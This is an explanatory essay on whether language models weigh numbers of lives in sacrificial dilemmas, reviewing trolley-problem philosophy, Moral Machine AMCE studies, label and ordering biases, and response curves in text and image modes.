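# Do Language Models Count Numbers in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas?

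## The dilemmas and what it means to count numbers

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save certain people only by harming others or leaving them to die. Philosophers devised the best-known examples in the 1960s and 1970s, in arguments about abortion and the difference between killing and letting die. Psychologists later used them to study human judgement. Researchers now present them to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and record whom the models would save.

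In most of these dilemmas one group is larger than the other, and many models save the larger group. They may do so because they weigh how many people live and die. They could also give the same answers because they tend to choose action over inaction, or because something in the wording happens to point towards the larger group. One question cannot separate these explanations because of how the standard cases are set up.

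### The standard cases

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, but most people find it appalling.

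In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976) called the puzzle the trolley problem, the name it still has. The versions that later researchers borrowed most come from a second article, *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), which replaced the driver with a passer-by. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and the passer-by can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the passer-by is standing above the line next to a very heavy man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Thomson held that the passer-by may throw the switch, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge case told her that pushing the man was not permissible.

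The numbers are the same in both cases, so something else must explain the different verdicts. Many philosophers point to a constraint, which is a moral rule against an act such as killing, even when the act would produce a better outcome. A person can therefore care a great deal about numbers and still refuse to push.

The Moral Machine is a website that moved the problem to a self-driving car. Visitors see two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and click on the one they prefer. The site builds its scenarios around nine factors. One is the number of lives, and the others are whether the potential victims are humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, young or old, fit or less fit, of high or low social status, crossing legally or jaywalking, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. A visitor who spares the larger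 group may therefore have done so for a reason other than its size.

### Putting a dilemma to a model

A language model receives the dilemma as text, called a prompt. The researcher describes the scene, adds a question and usually lists the permitted answers. These may be the options in a forced choice, such as pulling a lever or leaving it alone, or points on a rating scale. The model writes a reply, which the researcher turns into a data point.

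Because a model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers ask repeatedly and report an average or a percentage. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) collected twenty replies per prompt from GPT-4 and five from Claude-2, asking for ratings of how permissible an act was and whether the person in the story intended the harm. More replies give a more precise estimate. If a model would pull the lever in 70 percent of replies in the long run, an estimate from five yes-or-no replies has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 250 replies. Repeats measure only how consistently one model answers one prompt, so they can't be treated as a sample of people with different views.

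Models sometimes refuse to choose, often with an apology or a remark about how hard the question is. Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, built software that first flags refusals and apologies, then matches the remaining text to one of the permitted answers or marks it as inconclusive. In a preliminary test with a questionnaire about seeking gains and avoiding losses, there were no refusals when the researchers required answers in JSON, a rigid data format. Even with that format, three small models gave unusable replies to the trolley questions more than half of the time, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama and Qwen models gave none.

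Leaving out refusals can distort a result. Suppose a model refuses in 80 of 100 runs, pulls the lever in 15 and leaves it alone in 5. A researcher who drops the refusals will report that the model pulls the lever 75 percent of the time. If the model also refuses more often as the death toll rises, the reported percentage can change with the toll even though most of the change is in how often it answers.

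### What is permissible and what the model would do

Thomson asked whether the passer-by may turn the trolley. Whether he must, and whether a given person would, are separate questions. She thought that he may, and she sided with people who deny that morality requires him to. Someone who holds her view can say that turning the trolley is permissible and still leave the switch alone without contradiction.

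Studies of language models use both questions, and the answers can differ widely. Schelb and colleagues asked fifteen models to assess the morality of diverting the trolley, and separately to choose whether to divert it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated the diversion as permissible in 27.6 percent of its usable replies but chose to divert in 100 percent. With only the moral question, the model would have appeared mostly opposed to the sacrifice, and with only the practical question it would have appeared always willing to make it. GPT-4o mini had a smaller gap in the other direction, with 98.8 percent for permissible and 89.6 percent for diverting. Schelb and colleagues count mismatches in either direction as inconsistent. This seems too strict, because a model that calls the diversion impermissible and still chooses it contradicts itself, while a model can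 decline to do something it considers permissible without any contradiction.

The practical question is usually a better test of counting, because a model's preference between the two outcomes can shift over a wide range of numbers while its verdict stays "permissible". But the model is only writing about a lever. Its reply is evidence of what it will write in the same situation, and weaker evidence of what it would do if it controlled real machinery.

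### Three responders who agree at five against one

Number sensitivity is how much a responder's choice changes when only the number of people saved or lost changes, so it can only be seen by comparing several answers. A utilitarian verdict, by contrast, is the answer that produces fewer deaths in a given case. Pulling the lever to save five people and kill one is a utilitarian verdict, whatever led to the choice.

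Number sensitivity is easy to confuse with action bias and arithmetic skill. Action bias is a tendency to act, or not to act, regardless of the numbers. Arithmetic skill is the ability to compare and subtract numbers, for example to work out that pulling the lever leaves four more people alive than not pulling it. A model may do the subtraction correctly in its reply and still make the same choice it would have made with any other numbers.

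An invented example shows how these differ. A trolley is heading for some people on the main track, and pulling a lever will send it onto a side track with other people on it. "Five against one" means that five people live and one dies if the responder pulls the lever. One responder always pulls the lever. Another chooses whichever option the researcher has described with the word "save". The third chooses the option in which more people live, and picks at random when the numbers are equal. The table shows how many times each would pull the lever in 100 runs.

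| Responder | 5 against 1 | 1 against 1 | 1 against 5 | 5 against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows "save", when the prompt reads "pull the lever to save the people on the main track" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Follows "save", when the prompt reads "leave the lever alone to save the people on the side track" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

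With the usual wording, in which pulling the lever saves people, all three pull it at five against one, so this case alone cannot show why they pull. At one against one, the counter splits evenly while the other two still pull every time. At one against five, the counter does not pull, but the other two still do, killing five people to save one. At five against four, all three pull under the usual wording, and only the reworded prompt singles out the responder that follows "save".

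A careless researcher could miss a responder that chooses whichever option is described with the word "save". The most natural wording of each case tends to attach "save" to the larger group, as in "pull the lever to save the five" in one case and "leave the lever alone to save the five" in the other. With that wording, this responder gives the same answers as one that counts numbers whenever the numbers are unequal.

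Real responders are noisier than these, so researchers plot a response curve: the probability of acting against the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. The responder that always acts has a flat curve at the top of the graph, and the counter's curve climbs from 0 to 100 percent around a ratio of one. A common way to describe such a curve uses two quantities:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × ln(s/k))))

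Here s is the number of people saved by acting, k is the number killed by acting, a is action bias, and b is number sensitivity. Suppose one responder has a = 3 and b = 0, so it ignores numbers, and another has a = 0 and b = 2, so it has no bias. With five saved against one killed, the first acts 95 percent of the time and the second 96 percent. No realistic number of samples would separate them, because a single ratio gives one equation with two unknowns. At one against one, log(s/k) is zero, so only the bias affects the response, and the two responders act 95 and 50 percent of the time. At one against five, they act 95 and 4 percent of the time.

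At five against four, the responder with b = 2 acts only 61 percent of the time. It counts, but a ratio so close to one has little effect. A responder that counts but is reluctant to kill, with a negative value of a, may pull the lever at five against one but not at five against four. So a refusal to sacrifice four people for five doesn't prove that the numbers made no difference.

### Whether the numbers should count

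None of this makes counting the correct answer, because philosophers dispute whether numbers should count at all. John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, used a case from Foot in which one patient needs a whole supply of a drug to survive and five others need a fifth of it each. Foot had assumed that we feel bound to save the five. Taurek, supposing he had no special tie to any of the six, would flip a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people against one. He reasoned that each of the six stands to lose only his own life, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great. He also argued that the one patient, if he owned the drug, could keep it without wronging anybody, and that a third party may therefore make the same choice on his behalf. Derek Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that the owner's permission to save himself does not extend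 to a stranger. He also defended aggregation, the adding up of harms across different people, arguing that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. Parfit granted that there is something to be said for the coin, since it gives everyone a chance, but thought the greater number of lives outweighed it. In his view, saving the larger group gives each person equal weight. His reply about ownership is the stronger objection, because Taurek never explains why a permission to favour oneself should pass to other people. Whether separate losses add up is harder to settle, and a responder that declines to add them has not made an arithmetical mistake. Taurek's case is also about whom to rescue, and Thomson pointed out that it does not involve harming one person to spare five, though she thought he might want to flip a coin in the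 trolley case as well.

### Four conditions for a claim of counting

A model counts numbers only if its choice changes in the right direction when only the number changes, and this holds across wordings.

The change in how often a model pulls the lever has to be larger than the noise from repeated sampling, and the researcher has to test ratios where a change could appear. A model that pulls the lever every time at five against one can't pull it more often at five hundred against one, so ratios near or below one are more useful. A model whose rate stays at 50 percent across ratios fails the test, as does one whose rate stays at 100 percent, although the rate of 50 percent may come from flipping a coin on principle rather than from guessing.

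"The right direction" means the direction that counting predicts, which is towards the larger group. The phrase is not a judgment on whether Taurek was right. A model that became less willing to act as more people stood to be saved would be sensitive to numbers in a sense, but nobody would describe it as trying to save more people.

Changing only the numbers in a dilemma is harder than it sounds. Fränken and colleagues kept the wording of their stories nearly fixed, although they varied the structure of the harm rather than the numbers. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. In one version the loss depends on her renovation, while in another a city mandate would cause it anyway. Because little else changes, a difference in ratings can be attributed to that clause. A test of numbers likewise needs to replace "five" with "four" and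 leave the rest of the text alone. Even reducing the group to one person changes the grammar, and it may turn an anonymous group into an individual. Five against one is also the textbook case, so it probably appears many times in a model's training data along with the usual answer, which the model may simply repeat. If the numbers are reversed, so that five people are sacrificed to save one, that answer no longer saves more people.

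Finally, the pattern has to hold when the wording changes. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine's trolley-type format had itself produced people's apparent wish for cars to treat some lives as worth more than others. Language models can be at least as sensitive to format. When Schelb and colleagues reversed the order of the answers on a depression questionnaire, the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell significantly. They also rewrote the trolley problem as an equivalent choice about a crashing aeroplane. GPT-4o's rate of acting fell from 100 to 75.2 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B's fell from 100 to 45.6, while the rate for Cohere's Aya-23 rose from 30.4 to 100. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave the same answer throughout, scoring 100 percent on the moral question, the trolley choice and the aeroplane choice.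 These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But consistency across these three versions would not show that a model counts numbers, because the number of victims stayed the same and a model that always acts would also score 100 percent on each.

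## The effect of group size in Moral Machine studies

The Moral Machine varies many features of an accident at random, so it can distinguish a responder that counts lives from one that tends to act regardless of the numbers. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned its scenarios into text and gave them to four language models, and later studies have reused his method. Most of the large models in these studies save the larger group far more often than the smaller one. A few models do the reverse, but a flaw in how Takemoto's program arranged the options may explain some of these cases.

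### How the design isolates group size

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, in which each question changes several features at once and the researcher works out afterwards how much each one mattered. The larger group may be inside the car in one scenario and on the crossing in the next, and the other features vary in the same way. With enough scenarios, each of these features should favour the larger group about as often as the smaller one. If a responder still spares the larger group more often, group size must be the reason.

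Researchers measure this with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes and the rest are averaged over. For group size, the researcher takes the scenarios in which one group is larger, works out how often the responder spared that group, and subtracts how often it spared the smaller one. A responder that spares the larger group in 80 percent of cases spares the smaller one in the other 20 percent, so its AMCE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If s is the share of cases in which it spares the larger group, then

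AMCE = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

An AMCE of 0.9 therefore means the responder spares the larger group 95 percent of the time, because 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An AMCE of −0.3 means it does so 35 percent of the time, and an AMCE of zero means group size makes no difference on average.

In a properly randomised experiment, action bias cancels out. A responder that always chooses to swerve spares the larger group in half of the scenarios and kills it in the other half, so its AMCE for group size is zero. Takemoto's wording also keeps a preference for the word "save" from affecting the result. Each of his options lists the people who will die and then the people whom the car "will spare", so a responder that follows such words has no reason to prefer either option.

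The AMCE does not show how a responder's choices change with the difference in group size. Suppose the larger group has one extra person in half of the scenarios and four in the other half. A responder that spares the larger group 70 percent of the time with one extra person and 90 percent with four has an AMCE of 0.6. A responder that spares it 80 percent of the time in both cases has the same AMCE, and only a response curve can distinguish the two.

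### The human result

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the human results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), which drew on about 40 million decisions by people from 233 countries and territories. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the strongest of the nine preferences was for sparing humans over animals, and the second strongest was for sparing more lives over fewer. People all over the world preferred to spare the larger group, but this preference was stronger in a Western cluster of countries than in the Eastern and Southern clusters. Later studies of language models put the human AMCE for group size at 0.6 or 0.7, which means people spared the larger group in roughly 80 to 85 percent of cases.

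### The first four models

Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four are now several generations old. He generated 50,000 scenarios but gave GPT-4 only 10,000 of them because of the cost. In each prompt, he described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better for autonomous driving. In one scenario, the car either drives through a crossing and kills three elderly jaywalkers or swerves into a concrete barrier and kills its three passengers.

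GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose one of the two cases about 95 percent of the time. PaLM 2 did so in 49,989 of 50,000 scenarios, and Llama 2 in about 80 percent. Takemoto excluded the remaining replies and dropped a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never chose. These exclusions matter little for a model with a strong preference. If GPT-4 spared the larger group in 95 percent of its valid replies, and all its missing replies had spared the smaller group, including them would lower the share to about 90 percent and the AMCE from 0.9 to 0.8. Llama 2's figure is much less certain because about a fifth of its replies are missing.

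Saving more people was the strongest preference of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the second strongest of GPT-4, after saving humans over pets. But PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group. To find out why, Takemoto selected simple scenarios in which both groups were pedestrians, nobody was breaking the law and the car drove straight on. He then asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices to save the smaller group. It often replied that its choice would "result in the death of fewer people", when in fact more people would die.

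Random mistakes in addition wouldn't explain PaLM 2's preference for the smaller group, because they would push the AMCE towards zero. PaLM 2 may still have failed to count. The scenarios list people by type without giving a total, so a model has to add up "two elderly men and an elderly woman" to find that three people will die, and a weak model could get this wrong.

PaLM 2 may instead have misread the case. Each option names one group that dies and one that survives. A model that favoured saving more people but mixed up the two groups would choose the option that kills the larger one, and "fewer people" would accurately describe how it chose. This explains the negative AMCE better. However, PaLM 2 gave the same reason in scenarios that varied only physical fitness, where both groups were the same size and mixing them up could not make either death toll lower. This suggests that "fewer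 people" was a stock phrase it attached to choices made on some other basis. Takemoto also suspected that the model had overgeneralised from its training data. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it chose, and the layout of the scenarios offers a simpler explanation of the choices.

### Fifty-two models

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the experiment to 52 models. Most received 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios, and OpenAI's o1 received 5,000. About a sixth of the scenarios vary group size, so with 10,000 scenarios the standard error of the AMCE is at most about 0.025. The differences in the table are much too large to be sampling noise. The last column converts each AMCE into a percentage.

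| Responder | AMCE for group size | How often it spares the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | nearly always |
| GPT-4 versions | above 0.9 | over 95% |
| Mistral, Command R+ | 0.9 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | over 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| Humans | 0.6 or 0.7 | 80% or 85% |
| Gemini versions | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| Most Llama models | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60% to 95% |
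| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | 35% |
| PaLM 2 | −0.3 | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | −0.4 | 30% |

Most of the negative results come from small models. Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters favoured the smaller group, while larger Gemma models favoured the larger one. Llama 3.1 8B was the only Llama model with a negative value. But bigger models don't always prefer the larger group more strongly, since o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, has the highest value.

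The general finding about size in this study concerns something else. For each model, bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated its distance from humans, which combines the gaps between model and human AMCEs on all nine factors:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

Here m is the model's AMCE on a factor and h is the human AMCE. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to humans, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between model size and distance. This is little evidence about counting, because a model that matched humans exactly on the other eight factors but ignored group size would have a distance of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on which human value is right. That is as close to humans as the best GPT-4 versions came. o1-mini had a distance of 0.7, the smallest in its family, even though its preference for larger groups was well above the human level.

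### Whether the human figure is comparable

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto give the human AMCE for group size as 0.6 in some passages and 0.7 in others. The difference may be trivial, since a value near 0.65 could round to either. The larger concern is which human value the figure represents.

In Takemoto's 2023 chart, the human marker for group size shows the preference when the larger group has four more people, while each model's marker shows its average effect across all gaps. If people respond more strongly to larger gaps, as seems likely, the human average is lower than the marker. The later study probably uses the same human marker. Its human AMCE for species is 0.6, and Awad and colleagues found species to be a stronger preference than group size, so the average effect of group size could not reach 0.7 on the same scale, but the effect of four extra people could.

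If the human average were calculated properly, GPT-4 would exceed it by more than the published gap of about 0.3. GPT-4o, which appears to match people almost exactly, would probably exceed it too. The models with negative values would still be on the opposite side of zero from people, so this problem doesn't affect that finding.

The human figure also combines many people, while each model's figure comes from one responder. According to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, the website showed each visitor 13 scenarios, and the AMCE pools all of their answers. If 80 percent of visitors always spared the larger group and 20 percent always spared the smaller, the human AMCE would be 0.6 even though every visitor was consistent. The comparison therefore doesn't establish Takemoto's conclusion that models may make more uncompromising decisions than people, because disagreement among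 people with firm preferences would produce the same moderate average as hesitation within each person.

### What unbalanced scenarios can produce

In a balanced experiment, choosing "Case 1" should spare the larger group half of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reran Takemoto's program and found that "Case 1" spared more people in 6,256 (75 percent) of the 8,342 scenarios that varied group size.

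A model with no interest in numbers can therefore produce an apparent preference. If it always answers "Case 1", it spares the larger group 75 percent of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.5. If it always answers "Case 2", the AMCE is −0.5. More generally, if a model answers "Case 2" with probability q whatever the scenario contains, then

AMCE = 0.5 − q

Answering "Case 2" 80 percent of the time gives −0.3, which is exactly PaLM 2's value.

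Besides smaller groups, PaLM 2 favoured humans over pets, women over men, people of lower status over people of higher status, and less fit people over fitter ones. In the scenarios that Oh and Demberg counted, the answer that spared each of these groups was more often "Case 2". A habit of answering "Case 2" therefore explains PaLM 2's preferences better than a failure to count or read, although it may not be the whole explanation. A count of PaLM 2's answers by label would show whether it had this habit. The same effect could produce the negative values of Llama 3.1 8B and the small Gemma 2 models, but this is less certain because there is less evidence about their other choices.

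The imbalance also reintroduces action bias. Takemoto's program always assigned swerving to the same label, so a model that swerved whenever it could would choose that label every time swerving was an option. If that label also tended to spare the larger group, the model's choices would seem to depend on group size.

However, a label habit can't push the AMCE above 0.5, so it can't account for the results of GPT-4, o1-mini, Mistral, Command R+ or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that spares the larger group in 95 percent of scenarios errs in 5 percent. Even if all those errors fell in the quarter of scenarios where its usual label marked the smaller group, it would still have spared the larger group in 80 percent of that quarter, so its choices must have depended on what the options contained. Only values between about 0.2 and 0.5, as in some Gemini and Llama models, need a new test.

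Oh and Demberg first noticed the problem with Llama 2. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" in nearly all of its valid replies, and almost all of its moral preferences reversed. This is strong evidence that the letters drove its answers, but weaker evidence that a label bias explains the original result, because the model had chosen "Case 1" only 53 percent of the time. By the formula above, a bias of that size would produce an AMCE of 0.03. Unless the bias was much stronger in the group-size scenarios, something else contributed to Llama 2's original preference for saving more people.

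The 52-model study and Takemoto's later work both follow the earlier procedure, and neither describes correcting for the imbalance, so the flaw probably affects them as well.

### Results with balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each option was equally likely to spare the larger group, then tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. The correction worked as intended on one version of OLMo, an open model that chose "Case 2" in 99 percent of scenarios. Its AMCEs were close to zero on many factors, whereas choosing "Case 2" that often in the old scenarios would have given it an AMCE of about −0.49 for group size. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had consistent preferences on several factors, and their answers depended less on the labels.

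The researchers also checked whether four of the open models gave the same answers when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter. They combined eight templates with both sets of labels to make 16 prompts. Some templates swapped the order of the labels or of the accidents. Others added separators between sections, rephrased the instruction as a question, or told the model never to start its reply with "I". Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 prompts in 12.6 percent of scenarios, and the other three models did so in fewer than 2 percent.

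These figures cover every kind of scenario. Oh and Demberg separated out 1,006 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in size. For each change to the prompt, they compared three answers: the original one, the answer to the changed prompt with "Case" labels, and the answer to the same changed prompt with letters. They counted a scenario as flipped unless all three answers picked the same group. The table gives the average across all the changes and the result for the one that swapped the positions of the two accidents.

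| Model | Average flip rate | Flip rate when the accidents swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.6% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 16.2% |

Oh and Demberg treat 50 percent as the flip rate expected from guessing, but with three answers guessing gives 75 percent, because three coin tosses all match only a quarter of the time. Llama 3 8B's average of 45.4 percent is therefore well below chance, but that doesn't show that the model was responding to group size. A model that always picks the first option can also have a low average, because it chooses the same accident under most of the changes and flips only when the accidents swap places. When they were swapped, Llama 3 8B did no better than guessing. Oh and Demberg were right that it couldn't reliably tell a larger group from a smaller one, although the 50 percent benchmark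 doesn't show it.

Mistral 7B mostly chose by label when group size varied, with a flip rate of 64.7 percent when the accidents swapped places. On the other five factors tested, though, the rate was between 80 and 88 percent. Group size therefore overrode the label habit more than any other factor, which is evidence of some sensitivity to numbers in a model whose choices otherwise depended little on the content.

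The result for Llama 3.1 70B is much stronger. It gave matching answers in about 84 percent of scenarios when the accidents traded places, and Oh and Demberg report that its preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets were its most consistent. Much of its remaining inconsistency came from one template that listed "Case 2" before "Case 1" and "(B)" before "(A)". Its flip rate was 73 percent with that template and averaged under 14 percent across the other six, probably because the model mixed up the reversed labels. Even on questions with an obvious answer, where one option killed a group of people and the other spared the same group, reversing the letters lowered its accuracy from about 98 to 79 percent.

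The 12.6 percent figure should be compared with the results on the easy questions. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 64.5 percent of them correctly under all 16 prompts, so some of its inconsistency on the dilemmas is unrelated to morality. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". Their evidence supports this for small models and for factors such as age and gender, but not for group size in the largest open model they tested. They did not run the changed prompts on GPT-4, so its preference for larger groups may still depend on wording, although it was too strong to come from the imbalance.

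### Other languages and newer models

Takemoto's prompts were in English. *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2024) and *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) examined the question in other languages. As bin Ahmad and Takemoto note, the second study used the Moral Machine and found that a model's moral biases vary with the language. A model's AMCE for group size in English may therefore not hold in another language.

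There is less evidence on more recent models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, 95 percent of them released in 2024 or 2025. Their estimated sizes ranged from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Distance from human judgments was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger would be about 21 percent closer. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to humans, especially among the smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size.

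All of these trends concern the combined distance, which a model can reduce without becoming more sensitive to numbers. If a model already favours larger groups more strongly than people do, it would move closer to humans on this factor by saving the larger group less often.

Nobody appears to have published Moral Machine results for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how much the problems with labels and order affect them. A related study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), gives a reason to expect improvement in the strongest models. It measured how the form of a yes-or-no question shifts moral judgements, using three estimates of bias for each model. For GPT-5.5 at its low and high reasoning settings, all three were statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, had a clear bias on one of the three at every reasoning setting. A new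 Moral Machine study would still need balanced scenarios and reordered options, particularly for smaller models.

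## How choices change as the ratio of lives changes

Most large models in the Moral Machine studies save the larger group, but the AMCE does not show whether they respond to how much larger it is. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models by varying the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio rose. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a large number of choices between pairs of outcomes, and its results suggest that models place less value on each additional life as the total grows. This evidence is less direct and weaker, because it rests on assumptions about how choices reveal value.

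### Seven ratios in words and pictures

Yang and colleagues tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on nine dilemmas that set lives against lives, including a runaway trolley, a vaccine policy and a terrorist on a roof. Each dilemma has eight variants, depending on whether the agent uses direct physical force, whether the harm is a means of saving the others or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. The ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed is 1:10, 1:5, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 or 10:1, and the people have no traits that could favour one group. With five layouts of each scene, this produced 2,105 cases. No unequal ratio is as close as the five against four in the Absurd Trolley Problems, a browser game.

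Each model answered every case with yes (act) or no in three modes. In text mode, it was given a short description. In image mode, it was given a scene drawn like a simple video game, with the description printed in the picture. In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the printed text, then answered from what it had written. A difference between text and caption modes would suggest that the extra detail affected the answers, and a difference between caption and image modes would suggest that the picture itself did.

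### What the text curves show

In text and caption modes, most models had S-shaped response curves. LLaMA-3.2-90B, an open model from Meta, acted in about 10 percent of cases at a ratio of 1:10 and about 60 percent at 10:1. A bias toward acting would not produce this rise by itself.

Fitting the response-curve formula to LLaMA's two end points gives an action bias of a = −0.9 and a number sensitivity of b = 0.57. A model with these values would act 29 percent of the time at 1:1, and would need almost five lives saved for each life lost to act half the time. Without the bias, it would act 79 percent of the time at 10:1. In this fit, LLaMA responds to the number of lives but is also biased against acting, so it still declines in 40 percent of cases at 10:1.

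A constraint against using people as a means may be part of the explanation, since half of the variants involve such harm. In a separate experiment with groups of equal size, Yang and colleagues found that making the harm a means lowered LLaMA's log odds of acting by 0.42 in text mode. If LLaMA would otherwise act half the time, that lowers the rate to about 40 percent.

The curve does not show whether higher ratios could overcome this reluctance. If the fitted formula holds beyond the tested range, LLaMA would act 95 percent of the time at about 900:1. If LLaMA instead refuses certain kinds of act regardless of the ratio, its curve would level off well below 100 percent. Both patterns could look the same up to 10:1, so a researcher would need to test higher ratios, or fit a separate curve for each variant, to distinguish them.

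LLaMA's 60 percent is a share of cases, and does not mean that the model's answer in each case was uncertain. Yang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so each model gave its most likely answer. LLaMA could have a sharp threshold in every dilemma, acting from 2:1 in one, only from 10:1 in another and never in a third, and the average would still be a smooth curve.

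The average also covers different dilemmas at different ratios. Only five of the nine dilemmas cover all seven ratios, and one covers just three. If the dilemmas in which a model usually refuses were missing at 10:1, its curve would rise even if the numbers didn't affect its choices. The changing mix probably accounts for little of LLaMA's rise, because the image version used the same mix and produced an almost flat curve.

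Some cases may have omitted the numbers. In the published example of the terrorist dilemma, the text mentions "a crowd" without giving its size, so a model could not have responded to the ratio. Cases like this would flatten the text curves, so the models may be more sensitive to numbers than the curves suggest.

### What changes when the dilemma is a picture

With images, LLaMA acted in 30 to 35 percent of cases at every ratio. In the formula, this corresponds to a number sensitivity of at most about 0.05, down from 0.57, while the action bias changes little, from −0.9 to about −0.7. The model was still reluctant to act, but its choices hardly depended on the number of lives. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from Alibaba, also responded less to numbers, while the larger Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across the three modes.

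The models could read the text in the pictures. When Yang and colleagues asked them to copy it out, every model's transcript for this part of the dataset was at least 95 percent similar to the original. The caption curves were also close to the text curves, even though the models had extracted all the information from the images themselves.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of human psychology in which pictures trigger fast intuition and words encourage slow deliberation. Their results also fit a simpler explanation that doesn't require two systems of moral thought. The models may make better use of numbers that are in their text input, and copying out the printed description puts them there. If so, asking a model to describe the scene before it chooses might restore much of its sensitivity to numbers.

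LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an open research model, did not change its choices with the ratio of lives in any mode. It acted in about 10 percent of cases in text mode and nearly 100 percent in image mode. Yang and colleagues conclude that images bypass its safety training entirely, but they included LLaVA because it had little safety training. Answering yes always meant acting, so the experiment cannot show whether images made the model more willing to act or only more likely to answer yes.

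Google's Gemini-2.5-flash was the opposite exception, remaining sensitive to numbers even with images. Refusals are unlikely to have affected its results much. Its refusal rate was about 1 percent or less in every mode in the two other parts of the dataset where Yang and colleagues measured it, although they describe its refusal rate in text as high.

### Slopes and shares

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues summarized each curve by its slope. They put each ratio in its simplest form and subtracted the lives sacrificed from the lives saved to get a net benefit, so 2:1 becomes 1, 5:1 becomes 4, 10:1 becomes 9, and the reversed ratios become −1, −4 and −9. They then fitted a straight line to the rate of acting against net benefit.

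A responder that always chose the option with more survivors, and split evenly at 1:1, would have a slope of only 0.071, because a straight line poorly fits a rate that jumps from 0 to 100 percent around 1:1. If LLaMA's text curve never decreases between its end points of 10 and 60 percent, its slope must be between 0.023 and 0.036, a third to a half of that responder's.

Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini had clearly positive slopes with text and captions, but often had slopes close to zero with images. Gemini's slope stayed high in all three modes, and LLaVA's stayed near zero.

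This method treats sacrificing one person to save two as equivalent to sacrificing two to save four. It therefore can't show whether a model responds to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost or to the difference between them. A model that responded to the difference would favor sacrificing seven people to save seventy much more strongly than sacrificing one to save ten, but both count as the same ratio here.

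In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 10,240 trolley cases that varied the ratio of lives and the race, gender and profession of the people involved. For each vision-language model, they trained a statistical model to predict its answers, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share due to numbers fell from about 22 percent with captions to under 5 percent with images, while the share due to personal traits rose from 58 to 95 percent.

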